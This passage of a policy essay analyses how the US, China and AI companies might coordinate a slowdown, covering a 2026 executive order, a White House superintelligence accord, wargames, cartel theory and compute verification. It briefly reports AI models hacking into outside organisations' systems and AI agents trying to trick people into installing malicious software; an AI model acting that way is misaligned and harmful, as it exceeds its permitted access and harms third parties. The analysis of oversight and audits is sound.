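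Signatories also disagreed about how much a domestic limit would achieve. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, thought coordination among American companies was feasible, perhaps even straightforward, and saw an arms race with China as the much larger danger. If Zhao is right, binding the companies at home would solve the easier and less important problem. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors kept advancing. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was more hopeful about diplomacy and thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

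Others worried about who would control a slowdown. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many slowdown proposals give control of AI to a few actors, and he signed in the hope of finding a better design before a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave a "conflicted endorsement" because he was wary of companies shaping the rules for their own benefit and of what governments might do with AI.

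Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who does not work for an AI company, thought the wording was too soft and that the signatories should have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. thezvi agreed with that version but thought the statement would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop".

### Washington's hold over new models

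The government had already begun to get involved in the release of new models. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that encouraged developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* said that Trump delayed signing the tougher version after objections from the industry, including Sacks. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the order and a national security memorandum four days later as a turn towards caution by an administration that had placed relatively few restrictions on companies.

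Washington showed that summer how much power it has over companies' products. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for weeks when the government applied export controls to them. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 and released it in tiers with restricted access. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes both cases. A pact among companies could not make a member take its best product off the market for weeks.

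The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that Trump had in effect created a licensing system for frontier models without authority from Congress. It said the White House decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the company may release it. The think tank is a critic of Trump, but its basic point is plausible, because a company that has seen the government hold up a rival's models will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" request.

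The White House kept the review framework confidential. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Secrecy is a particular problem for the two-stage plan. If OpenAI can't see what the government demands of Google, it can't be confident that both face the same limit, and a Chinese negotiator would know even less.

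Delaying one company at a time doesn't end the race either. While Anthropic's models were suspended, its rivals could try to win its customers, which is what companies fear will happen if they stop alone. The government would have to apply the same rule to all of them to remove that fear.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of control that it calls for:

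1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
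4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies had good reason to mention hacking. By then Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents too. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. If that is right, an internal team is not enough, and the board committee could be the most useful of the four layers if it is willing to overrule the executives.

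The Accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", and the signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

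The companies had not said when they would do any of this. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
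| End of 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to gather independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises |

These dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the companies did not agree on a deadline for the auditors to finish. The board meeting is only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The standards are "internal", so each of the six companies could presumably set its own minimum.

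### Checking conduct without limiting pace

None of these measures limits how fast a company can develop new models. Under the June order, a company might wait 30 days before releasing a model, but it can start on the next one meanwhile. If it finishes a new model every three months, the public gets each one a month late, but the company still produces four a year. During the wait, it can also use the finished model to speed up its own research, which is the concern Pacing the Frontier raises.

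Brandon Houghton of OpenAI raised a similar problem when signing the statement. He said that if rules apply only to public models, companies may keep their most advanced systems private, and "we may slow access without slowing the frontier". To slow the frontier, the government would have to limit training or the use of new models inside companies, as Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days would.

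The four layers of the Accord affect work inside the company, because the controls apply during training. But the companies did not agree on a maximum size for a training run, a waiting period or a test result that would make them stop, so a company could meet every deadline and still train its next model as fast as before.

Rules about conduct can still slow a company down if failing a test has consequences. Suppose the six companies had agreed not to train a larger model until an auditor confirmed that the last one would not break into other systems. Given the incidents of 2026, several of them might have had to wait. thezvi favoured a similar rule, requiring a company that failed its safety tests to pause frontier training until it passed. The pace would then depend on how fast the company solved its safety problems, and the government would not have to set one.

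The Accord already has some of what such a rule would need. The companies will have auditors, and they have agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards. Musk's company signed, although it had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum. The companies would still need a common test and an obligation to stop. Each company's auditor reports to its own board, so the arrangement does little to reassure rivals or a foreign government.

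The states have gone further than Washington in making AI safety rules compulsory. But in September, the sponsors of the laws in New York, Illinois and California still asked companies for a separate agreement on the pace of AI development. Bores and the other sponsors called the recent behaviour of AI agents, including attempts to trick people into installing malicious software, a "warning shot". They probably wouldn't have needed to ask for that agreement if their laws already limited how fast companies could develop AI.

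### One national project

A government could go much further and merge its leading companies into a single project. If the United States did this, it would have no domestic race to regulate. Inspectors would have one set of laboratories to visit, and the president could order a pause without worrying about which company would gain from it.

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one project with several in terms of racing, the concentration of power, and security against theft. They tentatively concluded that merging the projects would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

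They thought a merger would reduce competition among Western companies but could either reduce or increase competition with China. Suppose three companies each have 100,000 chips and spend much of their effort repeating one another's work. A merged project would have 300,000 chips and could stop the duplication. It could use this advantage to take more time over safety or to build superintelligence sooner. Chinese leaders could not tell from the merger itself which it would do, and they might well prepare for the worse case by speeding up their own work. A project under government control would also look more like a weapons programme than three companies selling chatbots do. This could create the danger Katzke and Futerman described, that a rival attacks because it fears losing everything.

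The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer buildings, networks and employees to protect, and a government might defend it better than companies defend themselves. But it would be a much more valuable target, because a spy who got inside could steal everything at once.

The concentration of power is harder to dismiss. When several companies have similar systems, a customer refused by one can go to another, an employee who objects to one company's conduct can work for a rival, and each company's scientists can test the others' claims. A single project removes these checks just as its leaders gain control of the most powerful technology in the country. Congress could appoint overseers, but they would depend on the project for most of their information. A merger would also be difficult to undo, because someone would have to recreate the companies and divide the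 staff and chips among them.

Hadshar and Davidson's argument is a reason to prefer common limits on separate companies over a single project. Binding rules could remove much of the domestic race while leaving some competition. A single project becomes more attractive if companies keep evading the rules, or if the danger is so close that the government has no time to write them.

### What happened when people played it out

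No country has merged its frontier companies, so the closest thing to a trial is the role-playing game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied. Players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and cooperated mainly when governments made them.

In the game, *Intelligence Rising*, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. The teams choose their moves at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. A team can take up to two policy actions, such as passing a law or launching a cyberattack, and it decides how to divide its AI research between safety and new abilities. It can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. If a team deploys AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine, another roll determines whether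 the system is safe.

In most of the 43 games, governments raced each other by funding companies, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority, states raced directly, often after nationalising a company. This is a problem for the two-stage plan, because a government that uses its companies to compete with a rival has little reason to slow them down.

In the games, a government that took control of a company did not always make the final decisions. Partnerships in the United States often protected the company but left it to decide whether to deploy the final system. Nationalisation solved more of the coordination problem, and the facilitators thought that combining it with an international agreement gave players the best chance of a good ending. Few games reached that point. When players did agree to slow down or build together, the facilitator could ask each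 team in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a large research programme cheated.

The players' decisions about deploying transformative AI were even less encouraging. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy it the choice to delay. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players knew the risks well.

Some of these results come from the rules as much as from the players. The facilitators made nationalisation harder for the American team by adding checks to represent Congress and the courts, so the games can't be evidence that it is harder in the United States. They also designed the game so that companies would get ahead of governments unless governments acted early. And a player who cheats on the last turn doesn't have to live with the result, as a president or chief executive would.

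Another limitation is that most players were young, educated Europeans and Americans. The simulated Chinese government's concern for safety may therefore only show how people like them imagine Beijing. The facilitators reported that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president often upset agreements, but also that players struggled to portray presidents of different parties convincingly. The facilitators helped design the game and wrote the study, and they had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

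For these reasons, we can't use the games to estimate how likely a government is to nationalise a company or break a treaty. They are more useful for finding moves that a planner might overlook. In several games, the losing bloc attacked just before the winner could deploy its system. But players can also miss moves that real governments make. They seldom made outside audits of AI companies a priority, yet in 2026 the US government got six companies to promise such audits within about three months of the attack on Hugging Face.

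## Whether fewer parties make agreement easier

A treaty to slow AI could start with just the United States and China, while a pact among companies that covered the same developers might need about ten signatories. The smaller number looks like an advantage, and Scher and colleagues let only two governments change their draft treaty so that it would be easier to adapt. Most theories of cooperation support the idea that smaller groups agree more easily, but the evidence from experiments and real cartels is mixed, and a group of two has its own problems.

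### Larger shares and cheaper bargains

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It concerns collective goods, which benefit every member of a group, even those who did nothing to provide them. A member will pay for such a good alone only if its own share of the benefit is worth more than the whole cost.

Suppose a tool for checking what AI chips are doing costs $2 billion to develop and is worth $6 billion in total to the parties in the race. With two equal parties, the tool is worth $3 billion to each, so either would pay for it even if the other refused. With six, it is worth $1 billion to each, so none would pay for it alone.

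Six parties could still share the burden, but each would prefer the others to carry it. In a later dictionary article, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), Olson explained that two firms have a strong reason to bargain because each one's decisions visibly affect the other's profits. This reason weakens as the group grows, and in a group of a million nobody would notice if one member stopped contributing. Ten AI companies are much closer to two than to a million. Olson thought that small groups would normally cooperate if they had enough time to bargain, a condition that may be hard to meet in a race this fast.

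When members have unequal stakes, the one with the most to gain tends to pay more than its share. If one of the six parties stood to gain $3 billion from the chip-checking tool, it would develop the tool and the other five would get it free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. An AI company or country with an unusually large stake in a slowdown might likewise have to do more than its share, for example by paying for most of the inspections.

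Olson's argument applies better to work that supports an agreement, such as safety research or inspection methods, than to slowing down itself. A party that slows down alone may lose its place in the race, and that loss could exceed its share of the benefit even in a group of two.

Each racer keeps its profit, while everyone shares the harm. Dasdan (2026) explains in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that if the profit and the total harm stay the same, racing becomes more tempting as the number of parties grows. If racing earns a party $2 billion and does $6 billion of harm, a party that bears half the harm will hold back, but one that bears a sixth will race. Dasdan also scored the difficulty of several coordination problems and ranked governing transformative AI as harder than climate change or nuclear weapons, but the scores are rough judgments, so they add little to the argument.

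Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the companies, so a company that considered only its shareholders and staff would take very little of it into account. The American and Chinese governments represent about a fifth of humanity. Even if they cared only about their own citizens, they would take much more of the harm into account than ten such companies would. This may be a better argument for a treaty than the small number of signatures it would need.

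In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye gave three reasons why cooperation between states with no authority above them gets harder as the number of states grows.

**Bargaining takes more work with more parties.** Each party has to work out what the others want and predict what they will do. The number of relationships to manage rises from one with two parties to 45 with ten. Oye contrasted the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments had to cooperate to avoid a nuclear war, with the crisis of 1914, in which many governments failed to find a way out.

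**A large group is more likely to include an unreliable member.** This could be a state that cares little about the future, cannot tell whether others are cheating, or is too weak at home to respond if they are. Among AI companies, it could be one about to run out of money.

**Punishing only the cheater is harder with more parties.** If one of two parties cheats, the other can retaliate by cheating too, and only the original cheater suffers. If one of ten companies breaks a pact and the other nine start racing again to punish it, they also harm one another, so one breach can end the whole agreement.

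A large group can reduce these problems by setting up an institution with clear rules and penalties aimed only at the cheater. During the Cold War, Japan and the NATO countries used a committee called CoCom to keep a list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet Union. Everyone knew which sales counted as cheating, and nobody had a reason to retaliate over other sales. A shared auditor could do the same for AI companies. But Oye points out that parties already have to cooperate a great deal to create such an institution.

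Negotiators could make the group smaller by leaving some parties out, though this usually reduces the benefits and gives outsiders a reason to undermine the deal. In some cases it doesn't work at all. An embargo can fail if a single supplier stays out and sells the target what it needs, whereas two countries can open their markets to each other whatever the rest of the world does. An AI slowdown is more like the embargo, because one capable developer outside it can keep the race going.

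### How patient the parties must be

Economists developed a simple way to calculate how the size of a cartel, a group of companies that agree to limit competition, affects its members' temptation to cheat. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) sets out the condition for a cartel to hold together.

Suppose that *n* equal parties gain 12 in total in each period while they all cooperate, so each gets 12/*n*. A party that cheats takes the whole 12 once. The others then stop cooperating for good, and nobody gains anything in later periods. Let *δ* be what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth to a party now. Cooperating for ever is then worth

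(12/*n*) × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = 12 / [*n*(1 − *δ*)].

Cheating is worth 1. Cooperation is at least as good if 1 / [*n*(1 − *δ*)] is at least 1, so *δ* must be at least 1 − 1/*n*.

| Number of parties | Each party's gain per period | Lowest *δ* at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |

The value of *δ* depends on how patient a party is and how likely it thinks the arrangement is to survive. If the parties are perfectly patient, two of them can keep cooperating despite a 50% chance in each period that an outside event will end the arrangement, but six can do so only if that chance is no more than 17%.

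A period in this calculation is the time the others need to notice cheating and respond. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that outside events will end the agreement. If the others need a year to notice and respond, *δ* is 0.70, which is enough for two parties but not for six. If they need three months, *δ* is about 0.91, which is enough for ten. Quick detection can therefore make up for a large number of parties.

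The number of parties matters here because the reward for cheating stays at 12 while each party's share shrinks. It would not matter if the payoffs stayed the same as the group grew. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma where a party always gets 4 for racing alone, 3 when everyone slows down and 1 when everyone races, cooperation holds if *δ* is at least one third, however many parties there are. The game with shrinking shares is probably closer to the AI race, since a company that raced while nine others waited might take customers from all of them.

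### When one round can decide the race

The calculation assumes that the others can punish a cheater later. If everyone knew which round was the last, everyone would cheat in it, because nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round, so the agreement would fail from the start. AI developers don't know when the last round will come, but one of them might bring it about by cheating and winning the race.

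Suppose that a party that cheats has probability *q* of winning the race, and that the winner then collects the whole 12 in every later period. Cheating is now worth 12 + 12*qδ*/(1 − *δ*), and cooperation holds only if *δ*(1 − *q*) is at least 1 − 1/*n*. If *q* is 10%, two parties need a *δ* of 0.56 and six need 0.93. If *q* is 20%, two parties need 0.63, but six would need more than 1, so they could not sustain cooperation however patient they were.

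In general, patience cannot sustain the agreement once *q* exceeds 1/*n*, because a party would then prefer a chance of winning everything to a guaranteed share. The limit is 50% for two parties, 17% for six and 10% for ten. A decisive finish makes cheating more tempting in a group of any size, but agreements among larger groups fail at a lower *q*.

Fear of losing control of the technology, by contrast, makes agreement easier. If half of all victories ended with an AI system that nobody could control, and the winner got nothing from those victories, six parties could tolerate a *q* of up to 33%.

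Dividing a large exchange into small steps, Oye writes, also makes cheating less tempting. A country that wants to trade $30 billion for a billion barrels of oil can pay in instalments as the oil arrives, so neither side gains much by cheating on any one delivery. Governments or companies could similarly agree to slow down for three months at a time. This helps only if three months of secret work is not enough to win.

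### What extra racers do if nobody agrees

The number of parties also affects how dangerous the race is without an agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

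A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The parameter *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When *μ* is small, a weak team can overtake almost any other by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then calculated how much safety each team would choose if it did what was best for itself given the others' choices. The amount depends on what the teams know.

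- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, all teams choose a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With six teams, each can be only a third as careful as it would be with two.
- If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak teams take risks to catch up.
- If everyone knows everything, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A larger field makes the contest closer. The average lead is a third of *μ* with two teams and a seventh with six.

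The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, six teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, six teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 76% | 3% | 1.7% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 72% | 10% | 25% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best of six teams is rarely weak.

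The teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about capability, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. This suggests that inspectors should be careful about revealing how far each party has got. It isn't an argument against inspections, because the teams make no promises that anyone could check.

The model also shows why two states may be no safer than six companies. When nobody knows any team's capability, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. If *μ* is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50% chance of disaster, while six teams with an enmity of 0.25 have a 33% chance. The six teams are also safer in the other two cases. Their chance of disaster is 62%, compared with 67% for the two teams, when each team knows only its own capability, and 50%, compared with 67%, when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. So whether two states are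 safer than six companies depends partly on whether Google would mind Anthropic winning as much as the United States would mind China winning.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge, as companies would in a single national project. In their deliberately simple model, every team has the same enmity towards every other, and they race only once. The model is useful for seeing which changes raise or lower the danger, but not for estimating how large the danger is.

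### Laboratory markets and real cartels

Economists have tested how the number of companies affects cooperation by having people play companies in a laboratory. Each player decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The group earns most if everyone limits output, but each player can earn more by producing extra while the others hold back. AI companies in a slowdown would face a similar temptation.

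Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and ran new ones with two to five companies. Pairs sometimes cooperated by limiting production. Groups of three tended to produce about as much as theorists expect from self-interested companies. Groups of four or five never cooperated and typically produced at least that much.

Oechssler, Roomets and Roth tested whether larger groups just need more time to cooperate. They repeated a 1,200-round experiment in which other researchers had found that players slowly learned to cooperate. Pairs learned to cooperate, but no group of four did so permanently. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several other studies in which smaller groups cooperated more. One compared six, four and two companies, and cooperation rose with each reduction.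 In another, pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant when the players were managers.

Players in these experiments generally could not talk to one another, unlike people negotiating a pact. The results are therefore most relevant to companies that avoid negotiating for fear of an antitrust lawsuit. If four American companies each delay a model and hope the others will follow, they are in much the same position as the players, and cooperation failed in the experiments with groups of four.

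Members of real cartels do talk to each other, and their record is less discouraging for large groups. In the studies Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, cartels lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, but some survived for decades, and the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down.

Small cartels did not clearly last longer than large ones. In Richard Posner's study of American cases, 52% of the 79 cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the 28 larger cartels. With so few large cartels, that difference could easily be due to chance. Other studies disagreed about whether extra members shortened a cartel's life, lengthened it or made no difference.

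Levenstein and Suslow think organisation helps explain this. In their case studies, and among the international cartels that prosecutors caught in the 1990s, a trade association or sometimes a government was involved whenever there were many members. Large groups of AI companies might likewise need a strong version of the Frontier Model Forum, or a government to bring them together. That would weaken the companies' case for acting without governments.

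Researchers can measure how long a cartel lasted only if it formed. Large groups that tried to agree and failed may have left no trace, so the figures on duration are better evidence that a large pact can last than that it is easy to make. One study of 151 British industries looked at which ones formed cartels, and found that cartels became more common as a few companies gained more of the market, but less common again when those companies dominated it. The biggest companies in such industries may be too unequal to agree, or they may be able to limit competition without a formal agreement.

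New competitors and disputes over terms broke up cartels more often than cheating did. Both are serious risks for an AI pact, since new developers could overtake the members and a limit that seems sensible now may be out of date within months. A government can impose the limit on new companies in its own country, but two governments would still have to agree on each revision.

In a later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were significantly less likely to break up if they had planned how to handle changes in demand. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to fail. The second finding fits poorly with the repeated-game calculation, in which the threat of punishment holds the group together. The threat may still deter cheating, but a group that has to carry it out is usually at risk of breaking up. Parties to an AI agreement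 might do better to settle in advance how they will change its limits as methods improve.

If an AI agreement lasted as long as the average cartel, researchers would have about five years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. The agreement could also fail sooner than a cartel, because a cartel makes money for its members from the start, while companies that stop developing new models may lose money.

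### Why two can be an awkward number

Governments often want to outdo a rival as well as benefit themselves. Suppose an agreement brings the United States a gain of 3 and China a gain of 4. Both are better off, but an American government that cared only about its position relative to China would count this as a loss of 1 and refuse. If both governments thought this way, they could never agree, because any relative gain for one would be a loss for the other.

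Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that the problem hinders cooperation between two parties but matters much less when there are more. Among six countries, one that gains slightly less than a partner may still move ahead of the other four.

Few governments care only about their relative position. Suppose that in an assurance game, slowing together is worth 3 to each side, and racing alone is worth 2 to the racer and 0 to its rival. If each government subtracts a fraction *r* of its rival's payoff from its own, it gets 3 − 3*r* for slowing together and 2 for racing alone. If *r* is 0.2, it still prefers to slow down when its rival does. If *r* is above one third, it prefers to race even then, and the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. This fits another of Snidal's findings,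 that relative gains matter much less when the parties were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

Some scholars dispute these results. In an exchange published as *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that avoid the problem. Mosher argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003) that the claim about larger numbers also depends on inaccurate assumptions. In any case, extra countries would do little to ease concerns about relative gains in an AI slowdown if they stayed outside it and kept racing, since the members would fall behind them.

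Still, the United States and China fit the two-party problem closely. Trump wants to preserve American leadership, which is a concern about relative position. AI companies also want to beat one another, but their investors can make money even if a rival makes more.

Each government can also block the whole agreement. A pact among six companies could begin with five if the sixth was far behind, and the five could then press it to join. If Beijing refuses, no other partner can take its place. This veto gives each government a reason to hold out for better terms.

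Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats cooperation between states as two linked problems. States have to choose one of many possible agreements and then enforce it. Patience helps with enforcement but can make bargaining slower. Suppose two governments are dividing a benefit of 10 a year, and one could get 6 a year instead of 5 by refusing to sign for a year. It would lose 5 in the first year and gain an extra 1 in every later year, so it would gain overall by waiting if it expected the agreement to last more than five years once signed. Two governments planning a ten-year halt could therefore spend a long time arguing over the terms while their companies kept racing.

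### How reliable each party would have to be

A group of two can also lose its advantage if its members are less reliable. Suppose six companies sign a pact, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping it. The chance that all six comply is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If two states sign a treaty and each independently has a 70% chance of keeping it, the chance that both comply is slightly lower, at 0.7², or 49%.

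The two agreements are equally reliable when each state's chance of complying is the cube of each company's chance. For example, if each company has a 90% chance of complying, each state needs about a 73% chance.

| Chance that each company complies | Chance that all six comply | Chance each state needs for the treaty to do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 51% |
| 90% | 53% | 73% |
| 95% | 74% | 86% |
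| 99% | 94% | 97% |

The parties' decisions are unlikely to be independent. A company that sees its rivals keeping the pact has more reason to keep it too, and a technical breakthrough could tempt all of them to cheat at once. At the other extreme, if the parties to each agreement all complied or all cheated together, the pact would hold 90% of the time and the treaty 70%. Linked decisions make both agreements more reliable, but the pact's reliability improves more because it has more parties.

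The calculation also assumes that a single cheater ruins the agreement. If the agreement could survive one weak company cheating, it would hold whenever at least five of the six complied, which would happen 89% of the time. A treaty between two states could hardly survive either of them cheating.

A pact among six companies may not cover the same developers as a treaty between two states. A pact among the six signatories of the White House Accord would leave out every Chinese company. If a pact needed ten companies to cover the frontier in both countries, and each had a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all ten would comply would be 35%. Two states would have a 49% chance of both complying if each had a 70% chance, and would match the companies' 35% if each had a 59% chance.

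The treaty also depends on companies, because a state that intends to comply may still fail to control its developers. Suppose that each of the two governments has a 90% chance of keeping its word and has five frontier companies, each with a 95% chance of obeying it. The chance that a government and all five of its companies comply is 0.9 × 0.95⁵, or about 70%. If better inspection and heavier penalties raised each company's chance of obeying to 99%, that figure would rise to 86%, and the chance that both countries comply would rise from 48% to 73%.

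## Whether each side can tell if the others have stopped

Better inspection would make any of these agreements more reliable, but AI training is hard to inspect. A data centre looks much the same in satellite photographs whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so rivals need some way to see inside to tell the difference.

### How inspectors could check a limit

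Two long studies from July 2025 describe how each side might check whether the others have stopped. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* for RAND, an American research organisation. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* for a research group at Oxford University. Both teams assume that a party will cheat if it thinks it can get away with it.

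Suppose that several parties agree not to train any model above a certain size. Inspectors could check this in six steps.

1. Everyone who owns or uses thousands of AI chips declares where they are and what they are doing.
2. Inspectors count the chips. They pick some at random and trace each one from the factory to its current owner, to make sure nobody has diverted a large number.
3. They visit the declared data centres, look for hidden rooms as nuclear inspectors do, and install cameras that show signs of any tampering.
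4. They attach devices that record the data passing between the chips, or the power the chips use.
5. They re-run random parts of the declared work on computers they trust, and check that the results roughly match.
6. They interview staff and encourage whistleblowers, while intelligence agencies search for sites that nobody declared.

Steps 4 and 5 can each detect violations that the other misses. Suppose a company declares that its chips spent a month serving customers. Re-running some of that work shows whether it happened, but would not reveal a second job that the company left out. A power meter might reveal it, because the declared work would explain only part of the electricity used.

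Baker and colleagues point out that a system like this is only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of lies about declared sites but find only 30% of hidden sites, a sensible cheat would build a hidden site.

Showing that a data centre exists is also much easier than proving that there are no others. Counting chips helps because factories have made a limited number of them. But suppose a country has two million chips and inspectors can account for 98%. If the missing 40,000 were H100s running at full speed, they could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 in little more than a day. That would break the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which forbids training runs even a quarter of that size. The missing chips would matter much less under a slowdown that restricted only the largest runs, which use hundreds of thousands of chips.

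### What a random sample can catch

Re-running all of a company's work would take about as much computing power as the original work did, so inspectors would have to take samples. Suppose a company divides its record into thousands of segments and falsifies ten of them to hide forbidden training. If inspectors re-run a random 5% of the segments, they have a 95% chance of missing each false one. The chance that they miss all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so they catch at least one about 40% of the time.

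| Share of segments re-run | Chance of catching at least one of 10 | At least one of 30 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Inspectors would have to re-run about 26% of the record to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten falsified segments. They could also re-run a smaller sample every month. If the company falsifies ten segments every month and the inspectors re-run a new 5% each time, they have a 79% chance of catching it within three months and a 95% chance within six.

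Katzke and Futerman argue that verification between states can work without being close to perfect, because each side only has to be confident enough to prefer slowing down. In the assurance game where slowing down alone leaves a state much worse off, it needs to be about 89% sure that the other is complying. Suppose that Washington starts out 60% sure that China is complying, and expects that China would falsify ten segments a month if it were cheating. If Washington checks 5% of the segments each month and finds nothing false, it should be 71% sure after one month, 87% sure after three and 92% sure after four. The two governments would need some smaller, less risky restriction for those first months.

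These figures are correct only if re-running a false segment always exposes it. But AI chips do not give exactly the same result every time, so inspectors have to accept approximate matches, and a cheat could try to construct a false record that passes. If half of the false segments passed, the 40% chance of detection would fall to 22%.

Honest companies might also fail by accident. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails to match, inspectors who re-run 1,000 segments should expect one false alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear results in stages, first with a request for an explanation, then with a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown of the chips in question.

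### What is ready and what would take years

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify whether rules about the work done in data centres were being followed, but that states probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues divide the verification methods into six "layers". Each layer could in principle check a whole agreement, so if a cheat got past one layer, another could still catch them.

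| Layer | What it does | State of readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report a breach privately to inspectors, perhaps for a reward | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Gathers evidence through spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use |
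| Network taps | Copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Need development, and the best versions need redesigned equipment beside the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate how much work the chips did, for comparison with the declared work | Need development, along with trusted computers for re-running samples |
| Security features inside chips | Make each chip sign a record of its own work | Partly available, but probably hackable |

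The methods that are ready all depend on people, and nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. The technical methods could be more precise, but building them into chips would be slow. Harack and colleagues think new designs would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. Companies might also have to replace chips they already own. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

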